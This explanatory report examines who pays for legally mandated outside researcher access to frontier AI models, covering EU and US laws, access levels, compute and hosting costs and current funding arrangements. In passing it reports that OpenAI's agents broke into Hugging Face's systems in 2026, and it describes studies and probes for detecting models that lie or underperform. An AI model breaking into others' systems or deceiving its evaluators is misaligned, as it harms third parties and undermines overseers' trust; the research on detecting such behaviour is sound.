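# Who pays for mandated researcher access to frontier AI models

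## What is mandated researcher access, and what does the law require so far?

Mandated researcher access is a legal duty on AI developers to let people outside the company study their models. The duty would matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers usually keep these models on company machines, and the public reaches them through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Studying such a model in any depth takes processing time, engineers and security staff. If a law requires access without assigning these costs, someone still has to pay them, and who pays may affect what researchers study and report.

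A model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by feeding it vast amounts of data and adjusting the weights step by step until the outputs improve. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, so many companies guard them. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and researchers can study those without asking permission. To study a closed model, researchers depend on the developer's consent unless a law requires the developer to give them access.

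Compute is the processing capacity used to train, run or study a model, and laws usually use it to define a frontier model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Researchers' needs are usually measured in a much smaller unit, the GPU-hour, which is one hour on one of the specialised chips that run AI models.

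### What each level of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. A study of whether a model lies illustrates the differences. A false answer alone doesn't show that the model is lying, because it may lack the correct information. The researcher has to show that the model represents the correct answer internally but outputs a different one.

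A researcher with black-box access sends prompts and reads the replies. She might ask a factual question plainly, then ask it again in a role-play that rewards a false answer, and compare the two replies. Some developers also show evaluators the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Charnock and colleagues note that this helps distinguish a real limit of ability from apparent underperformance. With this access, she can catch a model contradicting itself, but she will have trouble telling a lie from confusion and is likely to miss rare lies. If a model answers falsely once in 1,000 replies, a sample of 100 replies has only about a 10% chance of including a false one.

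Grey-box access gives the researcher partial access to the model's internals. She may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. For a question with a one-word answer, she can then read the probability of the false answer directly, 0.001 in the example, instead of sampling responses until it appears. She can also fine-tune the model on candid answers about other subjects. If it then correctly answers a question it used to answer falsely, it probably had the information all along, and ignorance no longer explains the earlier answer.

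White-box access lets a researcher view and change a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between prompt and answer. She records them while the model processes many true statements and many deliberate falsehoods, then fits a probe, a simple classifier that computes a score *w·a + b*, where *a* is the activations at one point in the model. She chooses *w* and *b* so that honest statements score above zero and dishonest ones below. According to Charnock and colleagues, tools of this kind can reveal internal representations of "lying" and "honesty". A probe shows only that a pattern accompanies lying. To test whether the pattern contributes to lying, she replaces *a* with *a + cw*, for some number *c*, while the model is answering and checks whether the false answer becomes a true one.

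A researcher who works on the weights can go further and edit the numbers that produce the pattern, then test whether the lying stops on all her prompts. If she holds her own copy, she can also return to exactly the same model a year later. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) include stable versions in their main recommendations to companies, because research on a model stalls when its developer replaces it. They also found, from interviews and a review of published work, that researchers' needs differ sharply by field. Most evaluations of model behaviour needed little more than sampling outputs, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, often required inspecting and modifying the model's internals. A mandate limited to black-box queries would therefore serve most behavioural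 evaluations reasonably well but be of little use for much interpretability research.

Researchers can get deep access, meaning access to anything beyond a model's inputs and outputs, without receiving the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe APIs that run grey-box and white-box operations while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and evaluations on the developer's premises. Both reduce the risk of theft, but someone must host the model, which means keeping it loaded and running on machines that researchers can reach. A developer's compliance cost is what it spends on vetting, security, legal work and support to meet an access duty.

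### Researchers, auditors and government testers

Three groups of outsiders want this access for different reasons. Academic and independent researchers choose their own questions and expect to publish the answers. Auditors give an opinion on whether the company met a statute or standard. Government testers act under public powers, usually to enforce a law or assess a danger, and much of what they learn may stay confidential.

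In the example of the lying model, an independent researcher could ask why models lie and compare several companies' products. An auditor under the Illinois law would ask whether the developer carried out the risk assessments it promised in its published safety framework, which may or may not include tests for deception. A government tester would ask whether the lying poses a serious enough risk to justify intervention. The same person can fill each role at different times. An academic whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model is working on the Commission's question, even if she is independent of the company.

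American lawmakers have lately focused much of their effort on independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. IVOs are a type of auditor, though some proposals give them a wider role. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that frontier companies now largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Companies also largely control access for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit them, but no statute required either company to do so.

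### The law as of December 2026

Existing law provides access for government testers in the European Union and, from 2028, for auditors in Illinois. It mostly leaves companies to decide whether to give independent researchers access.

| Law | Who gets access | How deep | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office and experts whom the Commission appoints | Up to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Silent |
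| California SB 53 | No outside examiner; developers disclose and report | None | No access duty to pay for |
| California SB 813 | Nobody by right; a developer may hire a designated IVO | Whatever the two sides agree | The assessed party may pay, at market rates and never by result |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor whom the developer retains, yearly from 2028 | "All materials reasonably necessary"; no mention of weights | The developer may pay, never by result |
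| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No outside examiner; developers disclose and report | None | No access duty to pay for |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill only) | A yearly auditor; for the largest developers also a licensed IVO | Materials, records, personnel and systems; no mention of weights | The developer may pay the auditor; silent on the IVO's fee |

The EU's power to require access is by far the deepest. Under *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, says access can include APIs, source code, weights, tools for modifying the system while it runs, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may set minimum speed and throughput,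 and may order the provider to switch off logging that would track its evaluators. It selects the experts itself, through an open call or from the Act's scientific panel, and when judging their independence it must consider any contract they had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's chapter on evaluations and experts assigns the cost of any of this. The provider has to supply working access to the standard that the Commission sets, so it probably pays for hosting. For one way of hiring experts, the regulation refers to the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs the Union's own spending, and this suggests that the Commission pays them. Neither point is explicit, and a provider facing a large compute bill might interpret the omission differently.

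Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois was the third American state to pass a frontier safety law on the same template, after California and New York, and that it added an annual audit requirement. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must retain a competent third-party auditor every year, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. Because the audit concerns compliance with the Illinois Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, an auditor could probably complete it without running the model. The Act mentions model weights only as something for developers to secure, and has no provision for showing them to an auditor.

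Illinois also charges each large developer a pro rata share of the state's cost of running the Act, as New York does under the RAISE Act. The Illinois money pays for administration, and none of it goes to auditors or researchers.

The two older state laws rely on disclosure. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), they require developers to assess their risks and publish how they manage them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither requires annual independent audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 has companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while government bodies check the claims. This arrangement gives outside researchers documents but no access to the model.

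California's later law, SB 813, sets up a list of approved examiners, called IVOs, but does not require developers to use them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, and an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would create two tiers of developers, both based on the preceding 36 months. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate. This assessment would be broader than the one Illinois requires of its auditors,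 and the IVO's access to "systems" might well include testing a model.

The bill requires the developer to "retain" the IVO, which implies that the developer pays the fee, but it leaves rules on conflicts of interest and funding transparency to later regulation. It would also stop states from imposing their own duties in this area. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of this provision, so the Illinois audit requirement could end before the first audit is due. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026. It lapses unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

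No enacted frontier AI law in the EU or the United States gives independent researchers a general right to deep access. The five American measures that Kalkar and colleagues list as enacted by October 2026 deal with auditors, independent verification organizations (IVOs) or, in Virginia's case, a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

The Illinois Act removes one obstacle to researcher access. Under the Act, giving a third party a model mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" does not count as deploying it, so a developer can give researchers access without triggering the disclosures that go with a release. The matching clause in the FRONTIER Act covers developing and evaluating but not researching. This small difference could make companies more cautious about open-ended studies.

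The closest thing to a legal right of researcher access is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and lets researchers apply for access to platform data. According to Kalkar and colleagues, applicants must show that the data they request is necessary and proportionate to their research, and the company may propose other data or other means of access. Lawmakers could use the same procedure for AI models, but the costs would differ because the company would have to keep a model running for the length of the study rather than just hand over records.

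### Ways of paying, and three roles to keep apart

A legislature that created such a right would have three main ways to fund it. Under a developer-funded obligation, each developer pays for access to its own models. In auditing, this often takes the form of auditee-pays, where the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and Illinois has adopted a version of this. A levy is a compulsory charge on a class of companies, set by a formula and reserved by law for a stated purpose. The proceeds can go into a pooled fund, where a separate body holds and spends money from several payers.

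With public infrastructure, the state provides computers and grants researchers time on them. The American example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public-private programme that supplies computing power, data and models. Where no law applies, outside research relies largely on philanthropy and on credits, which are prepaid use of a company's model or cloud service.

Whichever of these a law adopts, someone also has to choose the researcher and someone has to control the machines on which the work runs. In Illinois the developer selects and pays the auditor, and can keep the whole review on its own premises. Under the EU rules the Commission chooses the researcher, but the provider may still run the machines. Other combinations are possible. A levy could buy time on a developer's servers for researchers selected by an independent board, or a developer could pay to place a copy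 of its model on a public machine that it cannot monitor. Control of the machines matters because whoever runs them can record every query, slow the service down or cut it off. The Commission's power to have logging disabled addresses only the recording.

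## What does deep access to a frontier model cost?

The costs of deep access are compute for the experiments, hosting, a research interface, security, vetting and legal work, and the researchers' time. If a law doesn't assign these costs, whoever already does the work pays for it. The developer holds the weights and runs the machines, so it bears most of the cost.

| Expense | Who bears it by default | How it grows |
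|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | The researcher, for queries bought by the token; the developer, for work on its own machines | With every query and training run |
| Hosting | The developer | By the month for each model version, used or idle |
| Research interface | The developer | Mostly fixed, with some new work for each model |
| Security | The developer for technical controls; both sides for screening, training and contracts | A large fixed part, plus monitoring of each project |
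| Vetting and legal work | Both sides | With each application and contract |
| Researchers' time | The university or grant funder | With the length of the study, including time spent waiting |

### Interfaces, security and staff

A commercial API supports little of this work. The research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed would return log-probabilities, accept fine-tuning jobs and offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. A developer could run it on the machines that serve paying customers or as a separate service. Bucknall and Trager thought a separate service might be preferable where strict security would slow down the commercial one. The separate service would need its own GPUs, which cost money even when no researcher is using them.

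Bucknall and Trager wanted old model versions to stay available. While a model is on sale, customers' fees cover most of its hosting. Once the developer retires it, researchers are the only users, and their programme has to pay the whole cost. Bucknall and Trager did not include reading and changing a model's internals in their core list, partly because the methods were immature in 2023. A white-box service would therefore take more engineering than the one they described.

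Outside access also creates security risks. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. With input from 39 experts, they assessed how much each type of access adds to risks such as theft, tampering and stolen credentials. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type overall and plain queries as among the least dangerous.

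Hurel and colleagues also divide up the work of controlling these risks. The developer is responsible for every technical control on their list, including sealed computing environments that block exports, hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. Both sides share the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones, such as screening staff, security training and reporting incidents. The report doesn't estimate what any of this would cost. Google supported the project and would bear such costs itself, so the list probably doesn't exaggerate what developers should do. The shared duties could still be hard on a small university group with no security department, because it might have to pass an assessment of its own security before getting access.

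Some of the cheaper controls conflict with researchers' independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging sessions and reviewing query patterns, but both would show the developer what a researcher is looking for. The European Commission can require a provider to turn off such logging. The provider would then need another way to detect theft, which would probably cost more.

Engineering, security and vetting are mostly fixed costs, so the cost per study depends heavily on how many studies share them. If *F* is the yearly fixed cost, *n* the number of studies a year and *v* the cost that each study adds, the average cost per study is *F/n + v*. Suppose a developer employs six people for this work at $400,000 each, including overheads, so *F* is $2.4 million. The fixed cost per study is then $240,000 with ten studies a year and $24,000 with a hundred. The salaries are only an assumption,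 but any programme that admits a handful of researchers will look very expensive per study.

The engineers and machines that provide access usually do other work too, so a developer has some freedom over what it counts as the cost of access. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes a similar problem with development costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, a figure that left out the training of a second model from which V3 learned. A developer has reason to undercount when trying to stay below a regulatory threshold, and would have reason to overcount when seeking reimbursement for researcher access. The paper recommends itemised reports that outsiders can audit, which would help in both cases.

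### Hosting a trillion-parameter model

Hosting is easier to price than staff because GPUs have a public rental market. For a model to answer at a useful speed, its weights have to be in GPU memory. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB).

An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has 80 GB of memory. Thirteen of them could hold the model's weights, but would leave only 40 GB for its intermediate calculations and for a running record of the text so far, which saves it from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is two servers, or 16 GPUs.

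Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, published median prices for August 2026 from an index covering 69 providers. The median H100 cost $3.38 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, so:

monthly cost = GPUs × hourly price × hours = 16 × $3.38 × 730 ≈ $39,500

Newer GPUs cost more per hour but have more memory, so fewer are needed.

| GPU | Memory each | Price per hour | GPUs needed | Total memory | Cost per month |
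|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | $3.38 | 16 | 1,280 GB | $39,500 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $4.47 | 8 | 1,128 GB | $26,100 |
| B200 | 192 GB | $6.22 | 8 | 1,536 GB | $36,300 |

The H200s are the cheapest but leave only 128 GB of memory free, which long documents or several users at once could soon fill. A year on the H100s costs about $474,000, more than most university groups could pay on their own.

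Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so one trillion parameters is a round number chosen for illustration. The cost rises in proportion to size, so a model five times as large would need about five times as many GPUs. Storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 8 would double the memory needed. Some researchers would want this, because rounding the weights to 8 bits slightly changes the activations they are trying to measure.

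These prices are also for ordinary cloud servers. A developer worried about theft would probably keep the weights on machines it already controls, where its costs may be higher or lower. The rental price is still a reasonable first estimate of what the capacity is worth.

### Three studies and their bills

A black-box study may need no dedicated hosting, because the researcher's queries run alongside those of paying customers. She pays by the token, which is a word or piece of a word in the model's input or output. If a model answers a question falsely once in 1,000 replies, she needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false reply, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With 500 such questions, and 1,000 tokens for each prompt and reply combined, the study uses 1.5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $15,000.

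With log-probabilities and one-word answers, the researcher needs 500 queries instead of 1.5 million, and her bill falls to about $5. Deeper access is cheaper for her in this case. The developer has to build and secure the feature, but can spread that cost over everyone who uses it.

An interpretability study is much more expensive. One common method trains a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that breaks a model's activations into parts that a person may be able to interpret. It converts the activations *a* at one point in the model into a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *a* from that list:

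*f* = ReLU(*W₁a* + *b₁*)

*â* = *W₂f* + *b₂*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W₁*, *W₂*, *b₁* and *b₂* to minimise |*a* − *â*|² + λΣ|*fᵢ*|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the lying example, one feature might be active mainly when the model gives an answer that conflicts with what it represents internally.

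Suppose the researcher runs one billion tokens of text through the model to collect enough examples. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the run takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the 16 GPUs finish in under four days. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so running them would take less time but the same amount of memory.

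If the activations at one layer consist of 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, one billion tokens produce 32 TB of data per layer, or 320 TB for ten layers. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately reconstruct the weights, so a researcher may not be allowed to copy this data to a cheaper university computer. Storage and analysis would then have to stay inside the developer's secure environment.

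Training one autoencoder with a million features takes about 133 GPU-hours, or $450, under the same assumptions. Researchers don't know in advance which value of λ will give useful features, so they train many autoencoders. Trying twenty values at each of ten layers would cost about $90,000. They also need the model itself to test what the features do, and hosting it for three months adds $118,000. The total is around $208,000, before storage and staff.

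Fine-tuning costs vary even more, depending on the method. The cheaper approach freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A run on 20 million tokens would take about 56 GPU-hours and cost $190, so 50 runs would cost roughly $9,400. But training needs more working memory than answering questions does, so it would require perhaps 32 H100s. Reserving those for a month costs $79,000, and the 50 runs would occupy them for only 12% of the time. A developer could cut each research group's cost considerably by letting several groups take turns.

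Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the training software has to store several extra numbers for each parameter. The total is typically about 16 bytes per parameter, which means a trillion-parameter model needs at least 200 H100s before counting working memory. A cluster of 256 costs about $865 an hour. Each run may be short, but few developers would find it convenient to clear a cluster that size for an outsider. Every run also produces another trillion-parameter model, which needs 16 GPUs for testing, whereas many adapters can share one copy of the original. Small "analog" models, built to resemble a frontier model, would avoid much of this expense.

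### Capacity the developer could have sold

Rental prices may understate what access costs a developer, because the opportunity cost of a GPU depends on how the developer would otherwise have used it. Lending a GPU that would have been idle costs little more than electricity. If the GPU would have served paying customers, the developer loses the profit on those sales, which can be well above the rental price.

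Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that access to frontier models is zero-sum. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no extra cost, but every additional user of an AI model takes up scarce chips. In the spring of 2026, leading developers were cutting back their offerings because they lacked capacity, and Anthropic was looking for space in other companies' data centres. Leicht doesn't expect falling token prices to solve this, because last year's capabilities get cheaper while the newest models keep getting more expensive to run.

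Leicht was writing about companies and countries that want to buy access, and the argument is weaker for researchers because they would use so little compute. If a large developer set aside 100 copies of its trillion-parameter model for research for a year, it would need 1,600 H100s, which would cost $47 million at the August rental price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at over $25 billion. The research copies would cost about 0.2% of that. Even if each GPU could have earned five times its rental price from customers, the lost sales would be less than 1% of revenue.

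Access is still zero-sum because one GPU can't serve two users at full speed. The conflict would be sharpest in the weeks after a launch, when demand is high and safety researchers most want to test the new model. At other times, researchers could run much of their work overnight or accept interruptions. Part of Leicht's argument also doesn't apply to research on older models, since those do get cheaper to run. Smaller developers have more reason to object. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line in the Illinois law, the same 100 copies would cost over 9% of revenue, although a sensible law would require far fewer from it.

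Scarcity can also pass quickly. In April, SemiAnalysis reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices and a rush for GPUs. By November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter article *AI* that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs by almost 30%. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggested that some companies had rented more than they could use. A developer with spare servers would find it hard to claim that a few research projects were displacing customers.

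These swings make it risky to fix a research budget in dollars. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rental prices had moved in opposite directions during the year. A fixed grant could therefore buy more black-box research and less interpretability work than planned, or the reverse. A law could instead promise a number of GPU-hours, which would protect researchers from price rises and leave the payer with the risk. It could also tie payments to a published price index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that tracks hourly rental prices for three types of Nvidia GPU across many sellers.

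### When data or compute can replace deeper access

Extra money doesn't help if the researcher can't reach the right part of the model. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite this investigation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and ask when an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or compute.

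They simulated three audits. For each, they trained a probe, a small neural network that uses whatever the auditor can see to estimate the answer to the audit question. They varied access, data and compute, and measured how well the probe did with each combination. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Higher levels gave the probe activations from hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the number of parameters in the probe. The probe had at most 200,000 parameters, so compute in this sense has almost nothing to do with the GPU bills for hosting or fine-tuning a model. If a combination with less access and more data gave an equally good audit, data could substitute for access on that task.

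The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give yes-or-no predictions, with gaps of varying size. They gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each model. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages, which an auditor can estimate better by collecting more of the model's outputs. A budget for this kind of audit should therefore go mainly to queries.

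The second task was to detect a dishonest developer who returns the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor requested. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to detect by picking a similar input that gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

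With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped once the auditor could see more than the prediction, but the benefit largely stopped after about 100 queries per model. In this setup, an auditor who suspects the developer of faking answers can't solve the problem by buying more queries.

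The third task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie. Goyal and colleagues trained the probe on between 100 and 3,000 transcripts, in which a system prompt hidden from the probe told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive.

| What the auditor has | Average AUROC |
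|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

On average, an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. For an auditor with 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

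At the assumed token price, the 3,000 transcripts would cost about $30 if each had 1,000 tokens. Labelling them would probably cost more, since someone has to establish which replies are lies. An interface that returned one layer's activations would help this auditor more than a large increase in her query budget. It would also be cheaper for the developer to build and secure than full white-box access, and would produce a tenth of the data in the ten-layer example above. It wouldn't be enough for a researcher who wants to change activations and see what happens.

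The right balance also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on French company Mistral's model. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Mistral's model was also the exception where more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator that based auditors' access on one company's model could easily set the wrong level for another's.

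Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from their training data. In one, the model denied knowing something after the user revealed a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar type of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. When the probe had access to hidden layers, more training data generally lowered scores on new lies slightly, possibly because the probe learned details specific to the first type. For one type of lie, deeper access also reduced the score. Someone planning a lie-detection study would probably do better to pay for several varied sets of lies than for thousands more examples of one type.

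The first two tasks used tiny models with only five inputs, and the third used benchmark transcripts from models that anyone can download. Another auditing method might also get more out of the same resources than these probes did. The exact exchange rates between data and access therefore shouldn't go into a law. The case is stronger for setting access and money together for each kind of study, because a large query budget was nearly useless for one task and most of what the auditor needed for another.

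## Who pays for outside research on frontier models today?

Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for outside research on frontier models. Foundations mostly cover salaries, while companies provide credits, machines and staff time. In September 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay an outside firm to evaluate it. No law requires any of this, so a company can change the terms of its support or withdraw it.

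### Credits and company programmes

In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits for research on how to deploy AI responsibly, its risks and its effects on society. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave free credits for research on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and Google had a program for academics who use its Gemini models.

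At the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, a $1,000 grant of credits buys 100 million tokens. The black-box study of lying would use up 15 such grants. The version with log-probabilities would need only $5 in credits, provided the API returned them for that model. Credits can't pay for the $208,000 interpretability study because the companies' ordinary APIs don't return activations.

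In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, which was supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed the access that six developers offered. They found that the cost of research on closed models kept some groups out, and that some developers subsidised API access in response. But the developers decided who got access, and could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Their selection procedures weren't always transparent or well staffed.

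Even with free credits, a researcher could have her account suspended if she broke a company's terms of service while testing a model's safeguards, and few companies had an adequate appeals process. Most didn't offer stable model versions either. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended more subsidised access and also wanted policymakers to set up a programme with an independent intermediary between researchers and developers.

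At that time, none of the six developers shared any information about how people used their models. This has changed a little. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study roughly 250,000 conversations with its Claude models. Two were at Stanford and Oxford, and the third was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered each question for every conversation. Anthropic's software then grouped the answers into categories. The researchers received the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and material that might help people misuse Claude. The contracts left the researchers free to publish findings that were inconvenient for the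 company, although a right to review accuracy could let a developer dispute an unwelcome result.

Staff time was a serious constraint. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't do this because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with more casual and creative use than Anthropic's data. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to Anthropic's data. More reviewers might have prevented some of these errors. Anthropic described the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, and hasn't yet decided how far it can expand it.

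### Foundations and joint funds

Credits rarely cover a researcher's salary, so most independent groups also need grants. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In early 2025, it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months.

Coefficient Giving has also made some large grants to single organisations. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Its *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and a separate $600,000 for compute in July. At the August rental price, $600,000 would host the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example for about 15 months, although a foundation can't make a developer supply the model.

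AI companies have also put money into joint funds. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund. It started with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. This is a small, voluntary version of a pooled fund. Its starting capital would pay to host about 21 copies of the trillion-parameter model for a year, with nothing left for salaries.

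The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project had £15 million from public and private partners, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing credits. Because the institute runs the programme, a contributing company doesn't choose on its own who will study its products.

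### What METR accepts from developers

METR has worked with most of the large American developers but refuses their money. METR says most of its income comes from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of people losing control of AI.

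METR accepts many free tokens from AI companies and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped providing them, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests. In an older fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder Beth Barnes listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives.

At the time, METR was also open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs. Many of these employees own shares in their companies, so under the old policy METR's income could have depended partly on the value of the businesses it was examining.

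Refusing this money makes hiring harder. In the same post, elizabethbarnes explained that METR needs people who could otherwise work at frontier companies, and that its fundraising limits how many it can recruit as pay at those companies rises sharply. An evaluator that accepted fees could probably grow faster.

Donors may also pay for security. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May attackers probed its servers and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) found no sign that they had obtained anything sensitive, but it increased its security spending after the two incidents. An evaluator with deeper access would hold more valuable information and probably need to spend even more.

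### Anthropic's arrangements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators and has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In September 2026 it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

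According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That figure is for each company's own spending, and Accenture's fee could be much smaller. Still, it averages $200 million a year, more than four times the $47 million cost of hosting 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model for researchers. If Anthropic spends on that scale, it could hardly argue that outside access in general is unaffordable.

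Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, but is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. Both do exist on a small scale, since the AI Safety Fund pools company money and the UK government supports METR, but neither was set up to pay for permanent teams inside every large developer.

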